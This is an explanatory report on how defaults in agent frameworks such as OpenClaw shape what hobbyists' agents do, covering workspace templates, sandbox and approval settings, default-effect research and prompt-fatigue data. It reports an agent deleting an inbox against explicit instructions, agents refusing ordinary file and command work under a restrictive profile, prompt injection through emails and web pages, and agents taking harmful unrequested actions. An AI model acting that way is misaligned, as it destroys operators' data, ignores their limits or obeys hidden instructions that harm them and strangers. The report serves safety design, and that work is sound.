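# How defaults in open-source agent frameworks shape what hobbyists' agents do

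## What agent frameworks ship and who runs them

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, memory, messaging channels and a scheduler. A language model on its own, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. The framework turns some of that output into computer commands, emails, calendar entries or public posts, and feeds the results back to the model. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free and open-source program that people install on their own computer or a rented server and message through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or a browser. Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, is a self-hosted rival with a similar loop of prompts, tools and stored memory. Paperclip, also open source, coordinates a group of agents as if they were a company's staff.

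Other people have already made many choices about an agent before it reaches its operator, the person who installs and runs it. A default is what the software does, or the text it supplies, when the operator changes nothing. In most software the defaults are switches and numbers, but an agent framework also includes plain-English instructions about the agent's character, working habits, memory and limits. These go into the model's input along with the operator's requests, so even an operator who never opens the files is running an agent with instructions someone else wrote.

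### The parts of OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw in anticipation of police and security investigations involving it. They read the source code, installed a February 2026 version on a virtual machine, and compared disk images from before and after each action. They found that OpenClaw is built around a gateway, a process that runs all the time, receives messages, routes them to the right agent and executes the agent's tools. Each messaging channel is a separate module that converts incoming messages to a common format, so the agent works the same way on Telegram as on Slack. The model usually runs on the servers of the company or lab that provides it.

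Tools are functions the model can request, such as running a shell command, editing a file, controlling a browser or sending a message. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives the agent a new ability. The scheduler lets the agent run when nobody is talking to it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break a handful of OpenClaw agents. It describes the scheduler's two mechanisms, a heartbeat that wakes the agent at a fixed interval and a cron job that runs a particular task at a particular time.

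What makes one OpenClaw agent different from another is mostly a folder of plain-text files called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives the current layout:

| Workspace file | Contents |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md (the operating rules) | Working procedures, priorities, limits, use of memory, notes on local tools |
| SOUL.md (the personality file) | Persona, tone and boundaries |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, "vibe" and emoji |
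| USER.md | The operator's preferences, relationships and current projects |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | Script for a one-time first conversation |
| MEMORY.md and dated daily logs | What the agent has noted down from earlier sessions |

Settings in the narrower sense are stored outside the workspace folder, in a configuration file called openclaw.json. The agent starts work in the workspace, but it can reach other files on the machine unless the operator turns on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can access.

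### One turn, from files to action

When OpenClaw announced version 2.0 in August 2026, its example of a simple use was an agent that watches an inbox for email from the children's school and messages the parent on Telegram when something important arrives. The parent might also ask the agent whether the school has been in touch that day.

The gateway receives the message, matches it to a session (a continuing conversation with its own transcript) and queues it, because a session handles one turn at a time. It then builds the system prompt, the text the model receives before the conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the system prompt consists of OpenClaw's base prompt, a prompt about skills, the workspace files and any overrides for that run. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model at first gets only each skill's name,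 description and file location. OpenClaw includes the full text of the workspace files up to a default limit of 20,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total, and cuts off the rest.

The operating rules are therefore in the model's input before it produces a word, so it does not decide whether to consult them. It is less clear whether early versions loaded the personality file the same way. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from the Northeastern University group behind several of the agents in the trial, describes the file in one place as text already in the input and in another as a file the agent opens because the operating rules tell it to. According to the current documentation, OpenClaw loads it in every session.

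The gateway sends the assembled text to the model provider. The model returns either a reply for the parent or a request to use a tool, here a command that searches the inbox. OpenClaw checks the request against the tool's definition, runs the command with whatever access the machine and the accounts allow, and returns the output to the model, which may then request another tool. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer, which OpenClaw delivers, and OpenClaw saves the transcript. A heartbeat turn uses the same loop, but the scheduler starts it.

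An agent sends a message by making a tool call, just as it does to fetch a school newsletter. The same loop can therefore produce an outbound action, meaning anything that leaves the operator's machine, such as an email to a stranger or a public post. A plugin can intervene by registering a check that runs just before each tool call. If the check returns "block", the call does not happen, regardless of what the model wrote.

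### Five places where a default can sit

**Settings in code** include the character limits above and the heartbeat interval, which was 30 minutes in the version that Shapira and colleagues used. The two that matter most for safety are the sandbox and the approval prompt, a request that the operator allow an action before the agent takes it. OpenClaw's project overview states that both ship switched off. Software enforces a setting regardless of what the model produces. For example, according to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the tool through which an agent can change its own gateway blocks changes to the command approval settings. But the configuration file is an ordinary file on the same machine, and an agent with an unrestricted shell and no sandbox may have other ways to change those settings.

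The operating rules and the personality file start out as templates, and they take effect only if the model follows them. OpenClaw's documentation describes the tools section of AGENTS.md, for example, as guidance that "does not control tool availability". The script for the first conversation is supposed to be deleted after use, but *Workspace Structure*, a third-party reading of the code, found that the version it describes had no code to delete the file and relied on instructing the agent to do it.

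**The setup dialogue** has two parts: an installer that connects a model, and a first conversation in which, as Shapira and colleagues describe it, the operator names the agent, sets its personality and gives some basic personal information. The answers go into either the configuration file, where software enforces them, or the workspace files, where it does not. The questions the dialogue omits matter as much, because those settings keep their defaults. Version 2.0 shortened the dialogue. The installer now looks for AI subscriptions, keys and local models already on the computer, and OpenClaw cut much of the remaining configuration or moved it out of initial setup, on the idea that people can finish configuring the agent by talking to it.

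OpenClaw's official documentation includes setup recipes. *Default AGENTS.md* gives the commands for copying the standard templates into a new workspace, and the project overview has a recipe for a hardened installation that sandboxes everything and makes workspace access read-only. A recipe has no effect until an operator follows it, and its effect then depends on whether it changed a setting or a text. The overview also tells people who run OpenClaw for themselves that "the defaults are tuned for you and none of this requires action", which gives casual operators little reason to read on to the hardened version.

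**An add-on or third-party installer** can also set defaults, in place of the maintainer, the person or body that decides what the framework ships. These defaults can be stricter than the original ones. The chipmaker NVIDIA distributes a version called NemoClaw that adds a sandbox, and Shapira and colleagues installed their agents with ClawnBoard, a tool that puts each one on its own rented virtual machine, away from personal files. (They then gave the agents unrestricted shell access, so their results do not describe an unmodified installation.) Add-ons can also loosen the defaults. OpenClaw's native plugins run inside the main process without a sandbox, and its skill registry may let an installation proceed with only a warning while a security scan is pending. A plugin is code and can enforce a rule, but the instructions in a skill, like those in a template, work only if the model follows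 them.

That dependence caused trouble for Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, in February 2026. Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to delete from a large inbox and to do nothing until told. It started deleting, and Yue, unable to stop it by phone, had to run to the computer. According to Yue's explanation, which appears in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026) by the developer Simon Willison, the size of the inbox triggered compaction, the step in which the framework condenses an overlong conversation, and the instruction was lost. Workspace files return to the model's context on every turn, so instructions in them are less likely to be lost this way than instructions in a chat message, but the model may still not follow them. An agent can also be more cautious than it was told to be. Shapira and colleagues told one of their agents to act autonomously, but it kept asking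 its operator for detailed instructions. Faulty scheduling in the early software may partly explain this, though the researchers saw no increase in initiative after an update.

Templates also differ from settings in how changes reach operators. At setup, OpenClaw copies any missing template files into the workspace and does not overwrite existing ones, so each operator has a separate copy. When a maintainer changes a default in code, the change ordinarily reaches everyone who updates and has not set that value. An improved template reaches only new workspaces, unless operators or a migration step replace the old files. Two agents on the same version of OpenClaw can therefore be using different versions of the default text. The agent can also edit its copies, including the operating rules, so an operator who has never opened SOUL.md may have a file that neither the operator nor the maintainer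 wrote in full.

### From weekend project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. Willison traced its names through the log of code changes. It was first called Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, on 24 November. It became Clawdis on 3 December and gained the description "Personal AI Assistant" on 19 December. Two days later, a change gave the templates "actual personality", according to the note on the change (Steinberger, 2025, *AGENTS.md*). The project was called Clawdbot from early January 2026, Moltbot from 27 January and OpenClaw from 30 January.

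The project was growing rapidly during its last two renamings. At its peak it gained 25,000 stars in a day on the code-hosting site GitHub, where a star is roughly a public bookmark, according to O'Reilly. Willison noted over 114,000 stars around the end of January and 196,000 by mid-February. By then Steinberger had "caught the attention of Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg", the heads of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026). On 15 February Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI and a plan to hand the project to an independent foundation. The handover followed in July, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026). The OpenClaw Foundation, a US nonprofit with a full-time team, now maintains the project. Its donors and partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

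Version 2.0, with work from 933 contributors, came out on 30 August 2026 and kept the sandbox off by default. TechSpot wrote that the excitement had faded by then, largely because bigger companies had absorbed the idea into products such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork. It described the remaining users as a smaller, more committed group.

GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that the project had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies of the code under other accounts) on 26 August. The Information reported more than 400,000 downloads on a single day in 2026, close to a peak of 500,000. These figures don't measure how many agents are running. Starring a project takes one click and doesn't require installing it. Downloads include updates and automated installations, and OpenClaw shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before work on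 version 2.0 began, so one operator who updated often could account for dozens of downloads.

### Who the operators are

In this report, a hobbyist operator is someone who runs an agent casually, without a security or operations team. The definition depends on circumstances rather than skill, so it includes a professional programmer who runs an agent on a spare computer at home, as well as Yue in the inbox case.

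The evidence about these people is indirect. Gruber and Hilgert write that OpenClaw lets non-technical users deploy powerful agents, but they are describing the software rather than reporting a survey of its users. Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that "a good proportion" of first-time contributors whose changes the project accepted are not developers. Contributors are not typical operators, but if some of them cannot program, the other operators are unlikely to be more expert. In forum posts, TechSpot found modest uses such as inbox alerts, summaries of network scans, flight comparisons and media libraries. The Information mentions that some operators take the precaution of buying a separate Mac Mini to keep the agent away from their other devices.

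Installation used to require typing commands into a terminal, which deterred some beginners. Specialists had trouble too. Shapira and colleagues call configuration "a messy, failure-prone process", and they had to install missing components by hand and use separate coding agents when their own got stuck. Version 2.0 has a guided installer that makes setup easier, so more people who have never seen a configuration file can presumably now install it.

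None of these sources gives the number of operators, the share who are hobbyists, or the retention rate of any default, meaning the share of operators who leave it unchanged. The foundation is not in a good position to find out, because it says an installation sends it only a version check by default, and operators can turn that off. This is good for operators' privacy, but it means the people who write the templates do not routinely learn how many operators edit them.

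## Why people keep the settings they are given

Economists and psychologists have spent more than two decades measuring how often people keep defaults, especially in organ donation and workplace pensions. More people end up with an option when it applies automatically than when they have to ask for it, a pattern these researchers call a default effect.

### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein of Columbia University compared European countries where people are organ donors unless they object (opt-out) with countries where they have to sign up (opt-in). Between 4% and 28% of people counted as donors in the opt-in countries, compared with 86% or more in the opt-out countries. The Netherlands, an opt-in country of about 16 million people at the time, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, with no effect on the rate. Johnson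 and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default.

Johnson and Goldstein estimated a much smaller effect on actual donations than on registration, a rise from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) followed 24 countries from 2000 to 2023, six of which switched to opt-out. Donations from the dead rose by about 7% on average, which was not statistically significant, and donations from living people fell by 29%. Their surveys and experiments suggest that one reason is that people under opt-out are more likely to believe there are already enough organs. Similarly, an operator can leave an agent framework's file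 unchanged, and the agent may still not behave as the file describes.

The pension evidence is closer to software, because it shows people keeping several settings at once. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) plan, a tax-favoured retirement account, in April 1998. Employees hired earlier had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. After the change, the company enrolled new hires automatically unless they refused, put 3% of their pay into the plan and invested all of it in a money market fund, a cautious, low-return choice. Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, 86% of those enrolled automatically were in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired before them.

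Of the new hires, 61% kept the default enrolment, the 3% contribution rate and the fund. Only 1% of earlier employees had that combination. Some of the people at 3% would otherwise not have saved at all, but Madrian and Shea calculate that if the default had only brought in new savers, about 53% of new hires would have been contributing 3%, rather than the actual 65%. So the default also held roughly one in eight new hires at a rate they would not have picked themselves. Retention ranged from 74% of those earning under $20,000 a year to 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000.

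*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found that half of the participants automatically enrolled in 401(k) retirement plans were still at the default contribution rate and in the default fund after three years. The effect of defaults on enrolment appears in randomised trials as well as in before-and-after comparisons. Two British firms randomly assigned 7,404 workers to opt-in, opt-out or a compulsory choice for a short-term savings account (Berk, Choi and colleagues, 2024). Nine months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher under opt-out than under opt-in.

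*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of defaults, with 73,675 participants. On average, the default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. Results varied widely. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in ten and lowered it in two. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and seemed smaller for environmental choices. Because of this variation, a maintainer who expects a 27-point effect from a particular setting could be badly wrong.

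### How much of the effect survives scrutiny

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 estimates of the effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. Two later letters in the same journal both argued that publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others, had inflated the average.

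In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) re-ran the analysis with a correction for that bias, and the average effect fell to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and they called the evidence for that group undecided. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure was 0.23 and the evidence leaned towards a real effect. In the other letter, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also put the corrected average for all nudges near zero, but they named defaults as an exception to their doubts. That exception is weaker support than it seems, because Goldstein co-wrote the letter and the evidence they cite for defaults is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, whose test for publication bias found no problem but is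 unreliable when results vary this much.

The corrected average depends on an uncertain assumption. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, and that the models get an average near zero by assuming that true effects spread symmetrically around it, which implies many unpublished negative results. Those results may exist, but the data fit equally well with most nudges having a small effect and a few having a large one. Taking only the positive side of each model's distribution gives an average of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. Maier and colleagues themselves found that effects varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work even if the average nudge does not.

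Little of this affects the pension results, which come from large groups of employees whose actual contributions the researchers could see. But it is a reason not to apply an average from the literature to an untested case, such as a text file in an agent's workspace. The time people have to decide also matters. In four experiments for *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), White and colleagues found that defaults helped when people had to decide quickly and made little or no difference when they had longer. Installing an agent usually involves several quick decisions, but the operator has months afterwards to reconsider them.

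The most serious challenge to the pension findings came from some of the economists who had helped to establish them. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) returned to nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Early methods would have put the average gain in saving at 2.6% of income. Following employees for longer and counting their withdrawals reduced the estimate to 0.6%.

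Several things eroded the gain. Employees without automatic enrolment gradually joined or raised their contributions anyway. Many people changed jobs before the employer's contributions fully belonged to them, and leavers cashed out 42% of balances. People also turned down the yearly increases more often than earlier research had suggested. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. (Acceptance was around 60% in data from Vanguard, a large plan administrator, so the rate depends on how the choice is presented.)

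Retention rates for agent defaults should therefore be reported with the time since setup, because some operators will change a setting when they dislike what the agent does. The effect of pension defaults shrinks over time partly because a person who starts saving two years late can make up much of the difference. For outbound actions, however, the early retention rate matters most, because an operator who tightens a setting in the third month cannot recall an email that the agent sent to a stranger in the first week.

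### Effort, advice and reference points

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a default: switching takes effort, the default looks like a recommendation, and people judge the alternatives against what they already have. Each reason could apply to someone installing an agent, though not equally to every setting.

The **effort** of changing a default lies more in thinking than in typing. Opening SOUL.md takes seconds, but a beginner has to know that the file exists and then decide what a good one would contain. Madrian and Shea describe a similar problem with pensions, where employees faced fifteen contribution rates and nine funds and put the decision off. Removing the default persona is easier. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw skips blank files, so an operator can empty the file without writing a new one. The research on effort is mixed. Jachimowicz and colleagues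 had two coders rate how far each study's design relied on effort and found no link between those ratings and the size of the effect, but they caution that the studies hardly varied the difficulty of switching. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), which covers nudges in general, reports that interventions on effort had the largest effects of the six kinds it compared.

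The **implied recommendation** has better support. In the same coding exercise, defaults worked better when people were likely to read them as advice, and Madrian and Shea concluded that many employees took the company's choice of fund as investment advice. OpenClaw makes the recommendation explicit by describing its defaults as "tuned for you." Someone who has never heard of a sandbox has good reason to defer to the people who wrote the program. Distrust can weaken the effect, so an operator who has read about agents deleting inboxes might defer less.

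People tend to feel a loss more than a gain of the same size, so the setting they start with matters as a reference point. An operator who turns on OpenClaw's sandbox in the second month gives up things the agent could do in the first, and will notice each of them. If the agent had started inside the sandbox, the operator would weigh an extra ability against an extra risk when deciding whether to turn it off. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people were likely to see them as the status quo, though this result was less certain under a stricter statistical test.

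The second and third reasons apply only to operators who have noticed the default, and many will not have. Columbia Business School gives clicking "next" during a quick software installation as an everyday example of accepting a default. Someone who sets up an agent the same way may keep its personality file without considering alternatives, so keeping it does not show whether they like the text.

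### How many operators edit the files

The closest measurements for agents come from the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in software projects. *Agent READMEs* (2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 public code repositories. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that four in ten instruction files have only one modification event in their history. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined AGENTS.md files with ten or more recorded changes and found that developers mostly added instructions or reworded existing ones.

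The 40% figure can't be used as a retention rate for OpenClaw's default text, because a developer who writes a file for a particular project and never changes it is keeping their own words, while an OpenClaw operator who does nothing is keeping someone else's. Professional developers who publish their code are also probably more willing to edit a text file than a hobbyist running an agent on a spare computer. Hobbyists' workspaces are usually private, and a survey of published SOUL.md files would overrepresent edited ones, because people who publish a file are more likely to have worked on it.

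A survey of how often operators keep default instructions would have to define what counts as a change. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) used a SOUL.md based on OpenClaw's. It added lines for the experiment, such as that the agent was born in its world and gets bored easily, and kept the line "You're becoming someone." The file tells the agent to update the files that serve as its memory and, two lines later, not to modify SOUL.md. An operator who changes a template's tone may likewise keep its more consequential sentences, so retention is best measured separately for each instruction.

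### A simple model

Let r be the retention rate of a particular default. Let p(default) be the probability that an agent running on the default shows some behaviour, such as posting in public without being asked, and p(changed) the probability for an agent whose operator has changed it. Then

share of agents showing the behaviour = r × p(default) + (1 − r) × p(changed)

With r = 0.8, p(default) = 0.5 and p(changed) = 0.1 (illustrative values, not measurements), the share is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, or 42%. If the maintainer rewrites the default so that p(default) falls to 0.05, the share falls to 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, or 6%. The table repeats the calculation for lower retention rates, with p(changed) still at 0.1.

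| Retention rate (illustrative) | Share when p(default) = 0.5 | Share when p(default) = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 7.5% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 8.5% |

The drop in each row equals r multiplied by the change in p(default), so a better default helps in proportion to the number of operators who keep it. With these numbers, it cuts the share by more than half even when only three operators in ten keep it. Persuading operators to customise their agents does less. If a campaign lowered r from 0.8 to 0.6 with the original default unchanged, the share would fall from 42% to 34%. If every operator made changes, it would still be 10%.

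The model leaves out three things that could make the 6% too optimistic. The first is that operators who change the default differ from those who keep it. In Madrian and Shea's data, the groups most inclined to save before automatic enrolment were also the most likely to change its defaults. Operators who want an agent that posts freely would keep a loose default and override a strict one. If tightening the default lowered r to 0.6 and raised p(changed) to 0.3, the share would be 15%.

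OpenClaw does not overwrite existing workspace files, so operators who never edit them may still have the old template. If half of those operators did, the share would be 24%. An agent may also rewrite the default text itself.

An experimenter can estimate the two probabilities by changing one file at a time. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes such a design with thirteen OpenClaw agents. One set differed only in SOUL.md and another only in AGENTS.md. All of these agents ran on the same model with the same heartbeat instructions, and none could write to its own SOUL.md. Thirteen agents are too few to estimate a probability precisely, but the same method would give p(default) if it used many more agents and included the shipped template as one of the conditions. The retention rate has to be measured among real operators.

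### When to make people choose

A maintainer can also set no default and require the operator to choose before continuing. Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied this approach in pensions in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009). When a company required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan, initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than under opt-in. Within three months of being hired, these employees had reached a pattern of saving that would have taken thirty months under opt-in.

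Carroll and colleagues also worked out mathematically when each arrangement is best for the people choosing. Forcing a choice is best when people strongly tend to procrastinate and want very different things, because any single default will be wrong for many of them and they will live with the wrong setting for a long time. A forced choice takes some effort from everyone at the start, including people who would have been happy with the default, but it spares the others the delay. If people do not understand the options, the case for a default is stronger, because a forced choice then leads to many poor decisions.

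By this reasoning, an agent's name and tone are good candidates for a forced choice, because tastes differ and anyone can answer the question. OpenClaw already asks about both in its first conversation. The sandbox is a poor candidate for hobbyists, many of whom could not say what it protects. Whether an agent may contact strangers falls in between, since the question is easy to understand but the consequences are harder to foresee.

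In the pension model, the best arrangement is the one that leaves savers best off, which is a reasonable standard when the saver bears nearly all of the harm from a bad setting. With outbound actions, much of the harm can fall on the person who receives the email or is named in the post. For example, if letting an agent send messages without approval saves its operator ten minutes a month, and one such agent in a hundred causes somebody else fifty hours of trouble in that month, the average is half an hour of trouble for others per agent, three times what the operator saves. An operator who understands this but thinks only of personal convenience will still choose the loose setting, so a forced choice does not solve the problem even when everyone is well informed.

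The fact that operators want different things is no longer a strong reason to let each of them decide, because their preferences leave out most of the harm, which falls on other people. Procrastination, a drawback in the pension model, becomes useful because operators with no strong view will tend to keep a setting that protects others. There is some evidence that defaults can work this way. Jachimowicz and colleagues coded whether each choice mainly benefited the person making it or somebody else, and found that this made no detectable difference to the size of the default effect. However, an operator who wants the loose setting and knows where to find it can still switch to it, so protecting strangers from that operator takes a rule enforced outside the default.

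## Acting without approval and without being asked

An OpenClaw agent can run commands on its operator's machine without asking for approval, and it can take a turn when nobody has messaged it. These abilities come from separate defaults, but they matter most together, because the agent may run commands while its operator is asleep.

### What happens to a shell command

When the parent asks whether the school has been in touch, the model calls exec, the tool that runs shell commands, to search the inbox. Before the search starts, OpenClaw's code runs several checks that don't depend on how the model words its request.

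The first is whether the agent has the exec tool. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* separates tool policy, which determines what tools an agent has, from the sandbox, which determines where those tools run. An operator can set the tool policy by choosing a profile, a named bundle of tools. The "coding" profile includes shell commands and file access, while the "messaging" profile leaves them out. Since March 2026, OpenClaw has given new local installations the coding profile unless the operator picks another.

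OpenClaw then runs the command in a sandbox if one is active. Otherwise, the command runs on the gateway host, the machine where OpenClaw is running, and can reach whatever OpenClaw's user account can reach.

The security setting on the host has three values. "Deny" blocks every command, "allowlist" permits only the programs on the operator's list, and "full" permits anything. Another setting, ask, controls whether the approval prompt is off, appears only when a command is not on the list, or appears every time. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the defaults on the host are "full" and "off", so the inbox search runs immediately, as would a command to delete the inbox.

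If the parent had chosen the allowlist with prompts for everything else, an unlisted command would wait for approval. OpenClaw can show the prompt on its browser page, in its phone and desktop apps, or in a Telegram or Slack chat, and the operator can allow the command once, allow it permanently or refuse it. If OpenClaw can't reach anyone, it blocks the command. An approval covers one exact command in one folder, and OpenClaw blocks a script that has changed since the operator approved it. Every installation includes these controls, but an operator who keeps the defaults will rarely see them in use.

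Turning off other tools does not make up for a permissive exec setting. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* warns that shell commands can create, edit and delete files even when the operator has disabled the agent's file tools.

### "Intentional UX"

OpenClaw runs host commands without approval prompts by default in setups with a single trusted operator. In the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security*, the maintainers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" and describe sandboxing as opt-in. Both defaults remain in the current documentation, which describes the program out of the box as a personal assistant for one trusted operator.

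The argument is sound but incomplete. A person who owns the computer and the agent does not need protection from their own instructions. OpenClaw also restricts who else can give instructions. By default, a stranger who sends the agent a direct message gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores their messages until the operator approves the code.

But the model also reads text from people other than the operator. The security page warns that somebody can hide instructions in a web page, email or attachment that the agent will read, even if only the operator can message the agent. This is called prompt injection, and any email in the parent's inbox could be used for it. The page advises operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit what it could then do. It lists tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and channel allowlists as the controls that software enforces. In a default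 installation, approvals and sandboxing are off and the tool policy allows shell commands, so the main controls left are those on who can message the agent.

The argument also does not cover ordinary mistakes. Summer Yue was a trusted operator and there was no apparent attacker, but the agent still deleted email it had been told to leave alone.

### How the default changed

The no-prompt default has a longer history than its name. While the project was still called Clawdbot, OpenClaw set commands on the host to the allowlist, with a prompt for anything not on it. That looks stricter than today's setting, but it made little difference to most commands. OpenClaw's *Exec Tool*, in its February 2026 version, explains that commands went to the sandbox by default, that the sandbox was off by default, and that with the sandbox off they ran directly on the host without approval. Each of these settings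 looked cautious alone. An operator who saw "allowlist" in the documentation could reasonably have concluded that the agent would ask first. (OpenClaw has since fixed part of this. If an operator explicitly sends commands to a sandbox that doesn't exist, they now fail.)

In early March, OpenClaw adopted a much tighter default, the "messaging" profile, which kept agents on new local installations from running commands or opening files until the operator changed the configuration. CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), an article on an OpenClaw fan site, collected the reactions. People who asked their agent to read a file or run a command got an explanation instead, and one wrote on GitHub that the agent had lost its command and file tools and become a chat-only assistant. Operators could fix this by changing one configuration value from "messaging" to "coding", and within about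 a week the maintainers made "coding" the default for new installations.

This is the closest thing to a field test of a deny-by-default OpenClaw, but it is weak evidence. CoClaw gathered complaints, and people who liked the tighter profile or never noticed it had no reason to post. The change also meant that the agent refused beginners' requests when they might have expected it to ask for permission. They might have objected less if it had asked to read a file and offered a button to approve the request. The episode therefore doesn't show that hobbyists will reject any default that restricts what an agent can do.

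OpenClaw version 2026.4.2, released in early April, made "YOLO mode" the default for commands on the host, with security set to "full" and prompts off (OpenClaw, 2026). For installations without a sandbox, this largely documented what the February version already did. The April change still probably reached more people than the March one, because the March messaging profile applied only to new installations.

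### The stricter settings OpenClaw documents

Operators who want tighter restrictions have two ready-made options, a preset called "cautious" and a longer configuration that the security page calls a "hardened baseline".

| | Shipped default | Cautious preset | Hardened baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Coding profile | No change | Messaging profile, with shell, file and automation tools blocked |
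| Commands on the host | All allowed | Only listed programs run without approval | All blocked |
| Approval prompts | Off | For unlisted commands | Set to "always", but no command gets that far |
| Sandbox | Off | No change | No change |

The hardened baseline also makes the gateway reachable only from the same machine, keeps conversations with different people separate, and has the agent answer in WhatsApp groups only when somebody mentions it. It would stop the agent from deleting an inbox by shell command, but also from searching for the school's email. The maintainers suggest starting with this baseline and restoring tools one at a time for agents the operator trusts. This is sensible advice for operators who know which tool a task needs, but much less useful to beginners.

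The cautious preset suits a hobbyist better because the agent can still do its work. The operator has to stop the gateway, then set the preset with one terminal command. Every unlisted program then triggers an approval prompt, and the list starts empty, so the first days could be tiresome.

Neither option turns on the sandbox. Once an operator turns it on, its defaults are strict. The standard Docker and Podman versions have no network access, cannot write to the system's main files and do not run as the administrator.

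OpenClaw also has a security audit for risky settings. It gives a broad warning about "full" but does not treat the setting as proof of a problem. The audit's automatic repair closes group chats that are open to anyone, tightens file permissions and turns the redaction of sensitive data in logs back on. It does not change the command settings, so a user can see that the repair succeeded and still have an agent that never asks for approval before running commands.

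### The argument from prompt fatigue

OpenClaw's maintainers haven't turned approval prompts on mainly because people stop reading them. "Prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them", they write in a post on the project's security plans, and after a few minutes people switch to YOLO mode so that work can continue. The maintainers argue that by then people have learned to click without looking. They want to show fewer prompts and make each one worth reading.

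The best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It is a useful comparison because it started from the opposite default. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in March 2026, in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code still asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports what people did with those prompts:

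- They approved 97% of them. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, they rejected 39%.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.
- Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands through without asking. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, for example any Python program.

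People who read every prompt might still approve 97% of them, because most commands are harmless. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% for people who had already seen fifty or more prompts.

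The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an operator with a real inbox. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. Even so, the drop within sessions is what the fatigue argument predicts and is hard to explain by a general lack of care. The maintainers appear to be right that a prompt for every command offers little protection.

That does not justify having no check at all. In the same study, Anthropic ran the dangerous commands past a classifier, a separate model that reviews each action before it happens, and the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). Out of 100 such commands, about 86 would get past a person clicking through prompts and 11 past the classifier. OpenClaw has neither prompts nor a classifier by default, so all 100 would run unless the agent's own model declined to issue them. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person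 had approved, while people stopped only six that the classifier let through.

Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026. The company's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose which mode to use, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

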